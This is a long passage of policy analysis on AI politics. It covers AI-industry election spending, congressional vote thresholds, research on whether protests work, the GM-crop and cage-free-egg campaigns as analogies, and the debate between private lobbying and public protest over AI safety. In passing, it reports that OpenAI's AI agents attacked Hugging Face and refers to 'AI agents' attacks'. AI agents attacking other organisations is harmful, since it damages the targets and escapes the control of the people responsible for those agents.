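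If Leading the Future wanted to frighten other legislators away from regulating AI, it seems to have failed. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two other state AI laws, both won House seats with Public First's help. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he dropped a planned $25 million gift. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

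### What were people voting against?

Wiblin says AI was not among the three most important issues in the election and guesses that it was fourth or fifth. Hashim also thought it had decided few races. The losses of candidates with AI money fit that view. Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in close races lost, but a swing against their party would be enough to explain this. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state. The nickname may have helped, but Wiblin says Democrats also won Senate seats in Mississippi and Kansas, so Andrews might have won without it.

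The clearest votes on anything connected with AI were local. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. These results are better evidence than a poll because the votes had consequences. But voters were deciding whether to have a large industrial building nearby. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and spoiled landscapes, and they might object just as strongly to a warehouse that used as much power.

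A survey question about "AI and data centers" has the same flaw. Someone with a high electricity bill, someone who has lost a job to software and someone who fears human extinction could all give the same answer, and nobody could tell from the total how many of each there were. A pollster would have to ask separately about catastrophe to find out how many voters fear it, and ask whether they would abandon their usual party over it to find out whether that fear affects how they vote.

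Local bans on data centers might slow AI down a little by making computing power scarcer, whatever the voters' motives. But a company that one city turns away can build in another, and that will satisfy voters who only want the data center somewhere else.

In Britain, *UK AI Compass* found that Labour had lost more than half of the people who put it in power, and that those leaving were the ones most worried about AI. This doesn't mean that AI drove them away. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who feel the system has failed them also tend to distrust AI, which they see as part of that system. The same disappointment could therefore make someone both fear AI and leave Labour. *UK AI Compass* also found that these voters went to Reform if they had given up on the system and to the Greens if they thought it could still be fixed. These findings don't show which AI policy would win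 them back.

Still, politicians may respond to what voters might do as well as to what they have done. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. He favors regulation, so he has a reason to say this, but the industry's retreat to safe seats and Donalds's change of position both support his view. Public opinion seems to have made it harder for companies to campaign openly against regulation, though that falls short of a mandate for any particular law.

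### Sixty votes and a veto

A bill needs a majority in each house of Congress, but a minority in the Senate can block the vote by prolonging debate (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote for it again. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. The table uses his count and assumes that everyone votes and every Democrat votes yes.

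| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 250 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The Democrats could probably find four Republican senators for a moderate bill. Wiblin names three who have already pushed for action on AI (Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn) and suspects others are sympathetic. But some Democrats may not vote yes, and each one who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

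Overriding a veto would be much harder. Forty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate would have to defy Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. Republican voters worry about AI nearly as much as Democrats do, but a Republican in a safe seat probably has more to fear from a primary challenger with Trump's support than from voters who rank AI fourth or fifth. Concern among Republican voters would have to become much stronger before that changed.

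These rules are also why Leading the Future could gain from its spending without changing many minds. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of these steps. If Trump vetoes it, 34 senators are enough to keep it from becoming law.

Congress has agreed on AI across party lines before. When Republicans tried to freeze state AI laws in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a larger bill. But blocking a proposal is easier than agreeing on what new rules should contain.

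Wiblin thinks some measures could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, enough to override a veto if the House agreed. The most likely to do so are tighter controls on chip exports to China, penalties for chip smuggling and a requirement that companies protect their models' weights from Chinese spies. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" for shutting models down. Most of these measures would make AI somewhat safer, and a company that had to improve its security before training its next model might even slow down. But the most popular ones appeal to people who want the United States to win the AI race. Wiblin sees no supermajority yet for rules that would slow the leading companies enough to make superintelligence safe.

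Congress can also attach AI measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defense bill. Trump could still veto the defense bill, but that would block the military's budget. This approach works best for small provisions that both parties can accept as part of a larger bargain, such as Wiblin's suggestion of more money for the federal body most likely to regulate AI. The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it finds unacceptable.

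The majority party runs the committees, so it can hold hearings without 60 votes or the president's signature. Committees can order company staff to testify under oath. Wiblin would have the committees ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, and whether any of them has withheld safety test results because they were so bad.

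## When do protests and corporate campaigns change decisions?

Voters who worry about AI but would never change their vote over it give a legislator little reason to act. Protest lets a smaller group of people who care much more put pressure on her directly. If 2,000 people gather outside a senator's office to demand independent testing of AI models, she might change her position for several reasons.

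A rally about AI might show a politician how much her voters care about the issue. Giving up a Saturday to attend takes more effort than answering a pollster, so a large crowd suggests that people care more than the polls show. She might also fear for her seat if the crowd looks ready to campaign for her opponent. Reporters might cover the rally and get people who weren't there thinking about AI. Strangers might also meet at the rally, form a local group and spend the next year knocking on doors. Protesters outside a company can also disrupt its business by blocking the entrance or persuading customers to leave and staff to stop work.

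What campaigners should do depends on which of these matters most. One enormous march might be enough to inform politicians, but a march that recruits activists is of little use unless someone gives them work afterwards.

### What rain reveals about rallies

People protest most where opinion is already moving their way, so a movement may win votes in the places where it held big rallies even if the rallies had no effect. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem by comparing counties where it rained on the day of a protest with dry counties that had been about as likely to get rain. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, which held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. Rain kept others at home, and whether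 it rained in a county that day should be unrelated to the county's politics.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Share of the population at the 2009 rally | 0.08 points higher (average 0.16%) |
| Local Tea Party organizers in 2010 | About 13% more |
| Attendance at the 2010 rallies | Roughly double |
| Share of the population voting Republican in 2010 | 1.04 points higher (average 15%) |
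| Chance that a Democratic member of the House retired | 9.4 points higher |
| Voting record of House members in 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

Dividing the extra votes by the extra protesters gives about 12 Republican votes for each additional person at a rally (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 21). The study's own estimate of the national effect, 3.2 million to 5.8 million votes, implies only about seven votes per protester. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably brought out people who already leaned Republican more than they converted Democrats.

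Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the Tea Party existed. The researchers also tested rain on other dates, and none had as large a combined effect. These checks make a coincidence unlikely, though rain may also have had some of its effect by reducing news coverage of the rallies.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked mainly by informing politicians. If they had, the effect on House members should have faded as members learned more about their voters from polls and elections, but it was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009. Recruitment fits the evidence better, because many local groups began with people who first met at a rally, and those groups were still raising money and finding volunteers a year later.

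### Most protests are not the Tea Party

Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five natural experiments on protest, which are studies that rely on chance events in place of random assignment. He is 90% confident that protests work in some settings. He had donated to a group that organizes AI protests and said he would prefer to find that protests work, but he excluded from his combined estimates a study which found that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests helped the Democrats. He left it out because rainfall in most of the comparison periods, when the protests weren't happening, also appeared to affect the vote. That left only two studies, on the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, for his estimate of the effect per protester.

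The first Earth Day, in April 1970, may have had the most lasting effect of the protests he reviewed. In surveys taken between 1977 and 1993, support for environmental protection still tended to be weaker in places where it had rained that day.

In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to immigration. The protests prompted a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting intentions and legislation. The exception was the wave that followed George Floyd's death, which increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislative work on racial issues.

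The Tea Party rallies and Earth Day both helped launch national movements, so they are probably poor guides to an ordinary march. Researchers may also be more likely to study protests that became famous. The 14 waves are a better guide to the typical protest, which achieves little. *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026), a Brookings commentary, argues that protest changes policy only when organizers sustain it and combine it with work on legislation. The Tea Party results are consistent with this, although the rain study doesn't show that rallies without such work would have failed.

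### The 3.5% figure

Activists often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that no nonviolent campaign in a large historical dataset failed once 3.5% of the population had actively taken part, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. But those campaigns were trying to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Such a campaign can succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and a crowd that large probably includes their friends and relatives. An AI company can keep training models while millions of people march, as long as its staff, suppliers and customers cooperate.

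The 3.5% figure describes a pattern in past campaigns, few of which grew that large. A movement that can bring 3.5% of a country onto the streets usually has far more supporters who stay home, and that wider support may explain its success better than the size of the crowd. Chenoweth has since pointed to exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising.

A campaign that wants one law or one company policy may need far less than 3.5% of the population to take part. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans attended the Tea Party rallies, for example. But even 3.5% may not be enough if the president vetoes the law.

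### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Protest can put an issue on the public's agenda quickly. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after a wave of Black-led protests, 48% did. Organizers often held marches in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcasts, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery.

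The political scientist Omar Wasow measured how these protests affected presidential elections from 1964 to 1972. He compared similar majority-white counties with and without a recent protest within 100 miles. The Democratic share of the vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher in counties near peaceful protests, and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower in counties near protests where protesters used violence.

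To check the second result, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when 137 violent protests followed the murder of Martin Luther King. In overwhelmingly white counties, a nearby violent protest cut the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain before the murder, or after most of the protests had ended, had no detectable effect on the vote. Wasow then simulated that year's presidential election without the violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs.

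The evidence that violence backfired is stronger than the evidence that peaceful protest helped. Dickens points out that Wasow had no natural experiment for the peaceful protests, so the counties that had them may have differed in some other way. The size of the backlash is also uncertain. Ordinary comparisons for April 1968 gave a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points, far below the rainfall-based estimate. Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were much more destructive than recent ones.

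Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, found that violent protests led to public disapproval but also to policy responses. Peaceful protests led to policy responses only when the protesters were Black. So the political effects of violence are less clear than Wasow's results alone suggest. Besides the moral reason to avoid violence, AI campaigners have a further practical one. They need allies among the engineers who build the models, and attacks would frighten those engineers first.

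### When extremists help moderates

Radicals could make their whole movement look unreasonable or make its moderates look sensible by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

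Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied at random. Then everyone read the same description of a moderate group in the same movement. In the animal rights experiment, some participants first read about a group that held peaceful marches, while others read about one that blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks.

Radical tactics made the moderate group slightly more popular. In the climate experiment, average support for the group rose from 69 to 73, and people were somewhat more willing to sign its petition or attend its events. Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates. A group that peacefully demands a permanent ban on superintelligence may therefore do little to make mandatory testing look moderate, though nobody seems to have run this experiment with AI campaigns.

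In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Participants also read about the groups one after the other, which encouraged them to contrast the two. Outside a laboratory, people may barely distinguish the groups, and opponents will try to make them seem alike.

Other experiments give mixed results. *The Radical Flank* describes two of them. In one, about a British university's catering, violent protesters increased support for the moderates. In the other, about fracking in the United States, the main effect was less support for the radicals. *They're going too far*, a preprint based on 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. Moderates who want to benefit from a radical wing probably have to make clear that they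 don't belong to it.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

In the 1990s European campaigners helped stop genetically modified (GM) crops, a profitable technology with powerful backers. GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, for example to help the plants resist insects. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and three companies, including Monsanto, had about half the market.

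Environmental groups and Green parties had questioned genetic modification since the 1980s, but most Europeans knew nothing about it. In 1996 GM crops began to arrive from abroad. The same year, Europeans learned that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, and in 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved GM crops, but newspapers became more hostile to GM food and campaigners grew more active. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

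Consumer groups, religious groups and farmers joined the environmentalists. Their protests were small, with no known march of tens of thousands, but they attracted attention. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others took off their clothes at the World Food Summit.

Campaigners also pressured supermarkets. The British chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the spring of 1999 the other major chains had followed. Supermarkets had little reason to defend GM food, because they could buy ordinary soya instead and risked losing customers if they kept GM ingredients after their rivals had dropped them.

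From 1997 several countries also banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more until the rules were stricter. They had enough votes to block approvals, so the EU had a moratorium in practice, though it never passed one into law. The moratorium lasted until at least 2002. By then seed companies faced different bans in different countries, and they came to support common European rules.

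The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about EU restrictions on GM crops. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment, but it did not rule on whether GM food was safe. By then the EU had started approving crops again, with strict rules on labeling and tracing. The ruling couldn't make supermarkets stock GM food or farmers grow it. In 2015 a new EU law let each country ban cultivation without having to show a risk to health or the environment, and most members did so for at least part of their territory. In 2018 Europe had less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with over 70 million in the United States.

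### What did the protesters add?

Mad cow disease probably made Europeans less willing to believe officials who told them food was safe, so opposition to GM food might have grown even without protests. Scares, hostile news coverage and campaigning all increased at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But a scare about beef gave people no particular reason to reject modified soya. Campaigners had spent a decade preparing the argument against GM food and had organizations ready when people became willing to listen.

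Farmers' interests are a weaker explanation. Some farmers joined the coalition, but it does not seem to have been a front for businesses that wanted protection from American competition. The biotechnology industry had more money than the campaigners, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

Weak demand for GM food mattered a great deal. The first GM crops saved farmers money but gave shoppers nothing they would notice, whereas Europeans were much more willing to accept similar techniques in medicine. But low demand alone wouldn't have led every major supermarket to remove GM ingredients within about a year, because most shoppers had been eating them without knowing it. The protesters' main contribution was probably to turn shoppers' indifference into a commercial risk for supermarkets and a political risk for ministers.

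The rules also helped opponents of GM crops in Europe. Companies needed permission to sell a new GM crop there, so a minority of governments could stop the technology by refusing it. AI developers in the US generally need no such permission, and a minority of senators can block regulation while companies keep building. A law requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model would reverse this, and a protest movement too small to pass further laws might still be able to block an approval.

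Many scientists think Europe was wrong to resist GM crops. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were more dangerous to health than conventional ones. That year, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop campaigning against GM crops. Europe may have given up higher yields and lower pesticide use to avoid a danger that was small or imaginary. The case shows that campaigners can stop a technology, but their success isn't evidence that they were right to stop it. The same methods would work as well against a useful AI system as against a dangerous one.

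The moratorium also did little to stop GM crops elsewhere. American farmers kept planting them, and Europe went on importing some. The moratorium still served Europeans who only wanted to keep the crops out of local fields, but a similar moratorium on AI would not protect Europeans from a superintelligence that escaped human control in another country.

### How to win a pledge about eggs

Animal welfare groups have developed a fairly standard method for corporate campaigns. Most American egg-laying hens once lived in small wire cages. Campaigners asked individual restaurant chains, food manufacturers and grocers to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, rather than trying to persuade millions of shoppers.

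Campaigners usually begin with a private request to the company. If it refuses, they name it publicly and add pressure in stages, with petitions, advertisements, protests outside its restaurants and complaints at shareholder meetings. The demand stays the same throughout, so the company knows how to end the campaign.

Suppose a pledge would cost a chain $5 million, and each month of bad publicity costs it $1 million. The chain will wait if it expects the campaigners to give up after two months, but sign if it expects them to continue for a year. Campaigners therefore gain from a reputation for persistence, and each victory makes their next threat easier to believe. Once a chain's competitors have signed, it also has less reason to fear that higher egg prices will put it at a disadvantage.

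McDonald's pledged in September 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in its American restaurants within ten years, and reported in early 2024 that it had done so. Many other companies made similar pledges, and the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, has reported that companies met nearly nine in ten of those due in the early 2020s. This figure relies heavily on companies' own reports and predates the 2025 deadlines for many of the largest American pledges. Walmart and Kroger fell behind on theirs, and Kroger replaced its target with a weaker one.

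The share of American hens kept without cages rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. Some of that increase came from laws in California, Massachusetts and other states, which applied to companies whether or not they had pledged to go cage-free. Campaigners still publish lists of which companies have kept their pledges, because a company that has already received good publicity for its pledge has less reason to pay for cage-free eggs.

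### Would this work on AI companies?

| | Cage-free eggs | GM food in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Restaurants and grocers | Supermarkets | A few famous developers |
| Alternative for the target | Cage-free eggs | Ordinary crops | None, if asked to stop building |
| Cost of giving in | A little more per egg | New suppliers | Low for disclosure, very high for a halt |
| How outsiders can check | Purchasing records | Laboratory tests of food | Access to the company's systems |

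AI developers are easy to identify, and several have consumer products that people could stop using. Customers can switch quickly between chatbots, so a boycott of a single company is fairly easy to join, but most participants would probably move to another frontier developer. Although such a boycott could reward a developer that has better safety practices, it would do little to slow the industry.

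The larger obstacle is how little a boycott would cost an AI company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in roughly $69 billion a year, so losing 1% of its revenue to a boycott would cost it about $700 million. That might be enough to get it to publish more safety tests or admit more outside inspectors, but it would not be enough to stop a company with such large computing bills from training its next model. Leaders who think they are building the most important technology in history may also care less about a year's sales than the leaders of a seed company or a burger chain do.

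In the GM case, campaigners convinced the supermarkets that stood between Monsanto and the public, so they never had to convince Monsanto itself. Banks, hospitals, universities and government departments that buy AI are in a similar position. A hospital could refuse to buy from any developer that hadn't let outsiders test its models, and it would give up very little as long as one good developer complied. It has much less reason to refuse frontier AI altogether, because it would lose a useful tool while its competitors kept theirs.

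Employees can put pressure on a company in ways that customers can't. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to help in warfare, after its employees protested. Their demand resembled those of the egg campaigns in some ways, because it concerned one named project that Google could drop without leaving the AI business. A demand to stop training frontier models would threaten the employees' own jobs and shareholdings.

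Campaigners would also have to check that AI companies kept their promises. Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause, and outsiders can't verify how long its later delay lasted. Campaigners who want something they can monitor would do better to ask for a test result published by a certain date, or for an inspector who is allowed to report publicly what the company is training.

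## Should campaigners persuade officials in private or press them in public?

A group that wants independent inspectors inside AI companies can demand them at a public protest or make the case privately to the official who drafts the rules. AI safety groups used to rely almost entirely on private persuasion. Since 2023 some have turned to open letters, marches and hunger strikes, and campaigners now argue about whether this helps or harms the people who still work with officials in private.

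### Memos and meetings

Some private persuasion happens inside government, where fellowship programs such as Horizon and Talos help to place AI specialists. Transformer credits this approach with the Biden order, parts of the EU's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading AI companies to test new models. Other countries then set up similar institutes.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which has been unusually open about its private work, estimates that outsiders can't see about 70% of what it does, mostly memos and letters to individual policymakers. Its co-founder used to come to meetings with an urgent prepared warning. That approach may work in a parliament of several hundred members, where one bad meeting does little harm, but it is riskier with the French executive, where perhaps three or four people matter for AI policy and all know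 one another. CeSIA now prefers to find out what an official is working on and help with that, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question about catastrophic risk.

The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the G7 group of rich democracies started, is a questionnaire that AI companies answer publicly. CeSIA says it added questions on whistleblower protection and severe-risk thresholds. Anyone can check that the questions are there, but only people involved in the discussions know who added them.

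The head of CeSIA guesses in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Companies get meetings more easily. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

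People who want officials to invite them back may also stop saying what they think. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, and its head now considers that a mistake. About ten groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk in it because they feared officials would dismiss the whole document, and CeSIA refused to sign.

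### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Over 100,000 people signed. Andrea Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that they included Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Having signatories from both parties lets politicians of either party support a ban without seeming to join the other side.

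The best-known protest group, PauseAI, wants a global pause on advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law. Members of a smaller group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's office. The crowds have been small. About 300 people marched past technology companies' London offices in February 2026, in what PauseAI's British branch called the largest protest ever held purely about the risks of AI. In March, a rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The same campaign drew about two dozen to a technology conference in September, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Turnout did not grow even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two rallies, but the March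 rally was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday morning.

PauseAI UK estimated in the spring that its protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 730 in November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that "hundreds" marched in November, which is too vague to show whether the trend held.

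A few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest. He later organized Stop the AI Race, which asked company heads to promise to pause if every other company did.

PauseAI UK also tries to influence politicians. In August 2025 it published a letter in which more than 60 of them accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the AI Security Institute could test it. The branch runs on about £100,000 a year, so even a small influence on Google or Parliament would make it good value.

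### Brief first, then ask for a signature

ControlAI, the group Miotti founded, combines private meetings with public commitments. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and then ask them to sign a statement about the danger. They have briefed more than 140 British lawmakers. In Canada, a single employee, Samuel Buteau, persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign.

ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it could get around human authorities or make them ineffective, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A week later more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government answered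 that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one will probably get little further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

According to Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!*, ControlAI also advised on the American ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November.

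ControlAI's record is easier to check than CeSIA's because signatures and bills are public. But legislators give up little by signing a statement, and those who introduce a bill that cannot pass won't have to face its effects.

### Who deserves the credit?

Several things that campaigners wanted have happened. The table lists some of them with the campaigns that could claim them and other possible causes.

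| What happened | Who could claim it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Google let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release | PauseAI UK, whose letter came a few months earlier | Press coverage; the institute's own requests |
| Canada's parliament held hearings on superintelligence | ControlAI | News about AI; MPs' own interest |
| Legislators in Britain and the US proposed bans | ControlAI; the October 2025 statement | The attack on Hugging Face |
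| Three company heads spoke for limits or a global pact | Hunger strikers, marchers, the staff letter | AI agents' attacks; the midterms; the companies' own interests |

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaigns, and most of the reports come from people who need donors to believe in their work. Even honest reporters make mistakes. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that activists rallied around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams and forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

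The groups' own measures of success can also mislead them. CeSIA counts how often official documents adopt its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so a group could raise its count by asking for less. ControlAI could raise its own count by briefing the most sympathetic legislators first.

Totals across the whole field avoid some of these problems but don't show who caused the change. The head of CeSIA reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent, because growth from five to 40 over three and a half years is three doublings, or one every 14 months.

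ControlAI could produce much better evidence by choosing at random which legislators to brief first. From a list of 200 it had never met, it could brief 100 in spring and the rest in autumn. If 25 of the first group and 5 of the second had signed by summer, the briefings probably caused about 20 signatures. The true effect might be larger, because briefed legislators might persuade unbriefed ones to sign. Votes and amendments would be a more demanding test than signatures.

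A group that advises three officials can't run an experiment, but it could write down beforehand what it expects to change and by when, and publish its failures along with its successes. An independent evaluator could compare drafts of a rule from before and after a memo, and ask the officials in confidence, especially those who rejected the advice, what, if anything, changed their minds. A badly run march attracts critics, but without checks like these, bad private advice can go unnoticed for years.

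### The case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the most detailed argument against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He thinks a movement would commit itself to demands that soon go out of date. Experts can change their advice when the technology changes, but people who have marched for a demand may see any change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people died, but there is no similar record for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

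One of his examples of an outdated demand was a limit on models trained with around 10²⁵ computing operations. A year later, Sanders and Casar put the same number in their bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But the bill would have a new cabinet secretary adjust the number every year, so they seem to have recognized that a fixed limit would become outdated.

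Leicht also expects opponents to dismiss an organized movement as fake. He argues that when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws, senators believed the public anger was genuine, and that it would have counted for less if donors had recruited the protesters. Opponents have since made the accusation he predicted. Eastman (2026) mocked the protests on a conservative blog in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacked the American bill because ControlAI gets money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

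These are partisan outlets that would probably have opposed the bill anyway, so their opposition isn't evidence that the accusation changed anyone's mind. Democrats also called the Tea Party fake in 2009, yet its rallies still seem to have shifted votes. The accusation does the most damage if protests work by informing politicians, and less if they work by recruiting activists, as the Tea Party evidence suggests they do.

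Polarization is another worry, because a voter who learns that the other party wants to pause AI may decide to oppose a pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the proposed American ban as the work of leading progressives, so it could become a party cause. According to Wiblin, voters have not yet polarized on the issue.

Expert groups could also lose officials' trust because of what protesters do. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but he doubts that anyone will see AI groups that way, because they often share donors. He writes that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety groups get their money. Setting up one organization to advise and another to protest may therefore not protect officials' trust in the advisers if the same donors fund both.

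The worst fear about public pressure is that it could lead to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced in which he said that burning down the labs was the proper reaction to the AI race. He later said he regretted the remarks.

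Transformer suggests that a movement could make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. Climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades, and there have been few attacks on oil executives. If the accusation against the man is true, contact with a nonviolent group didn't stop him, but nobody knows what he would have done without that contact.

### Why private access may not be enough

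Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, replies that officials and companies have little reason to listen to advisers who can't impose consequences for refusing. A company that lets outsiders test its models can stop whenever it likes. If the public were angry enough, she argues, companies would beg for the tests to prove that their models were safe. She also thinks that AI will become political even if campaigners stay silent, and that their silence would let companies and politicians shape the public's views first.

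Her answer to the problem of outdated demands is that a campaign needs to say what it wants, and legislators can work out the thresholds. "Pause AI" is hard to misunderstand, and a pause would make companies prove that a model is safe before they build it. But the bill can still become outdated even if the slogan doesn't, so once legislators write a threshold, someone has to know when it is out of date.

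The history of private persuasion partly supports Elmore. Trump canceled Biden's order with a signature, and CeSIA's co-founder admits that access to a minister's office may disappear on election day. Companies also hold seven times as many meetings in Brussels as civil society groups do, so campaigners are unlikely to get more private access than companies. Public pressure has so far achieved no more in Britain, where the government rejected the ban despite the marches and the 70 signatures.

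Extreme demands may still make other demands look moderate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were before Congress by 4 December and would have let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. They came about ten weeks after the proposed ban, as we would expect if Elmore's argument is right. But they also came a month after the Democrats won both houses, which is probably a better explanation.

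CeSIA's practice suggests that the two approaches depend on each other. It commissioned a poll that found nine French people in favor of "red lines" for AI for every one against, and it uses the result in private to tell advisers that they can support a measure without political risk. Leicht could accept this, because he thinks public support already exists and wants only to keep organizers from damaging it. He and Elmore disagree about whether unorganized support is enough. Leicht can cite the 99 to 1 vote as evidence that it is, but that vote stopped a new law. Because AI is a low priority for most voters, it is doubtful that unorganized support could get a law passed against the opposition of the companies and the president.

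### Jobs, children and data centers

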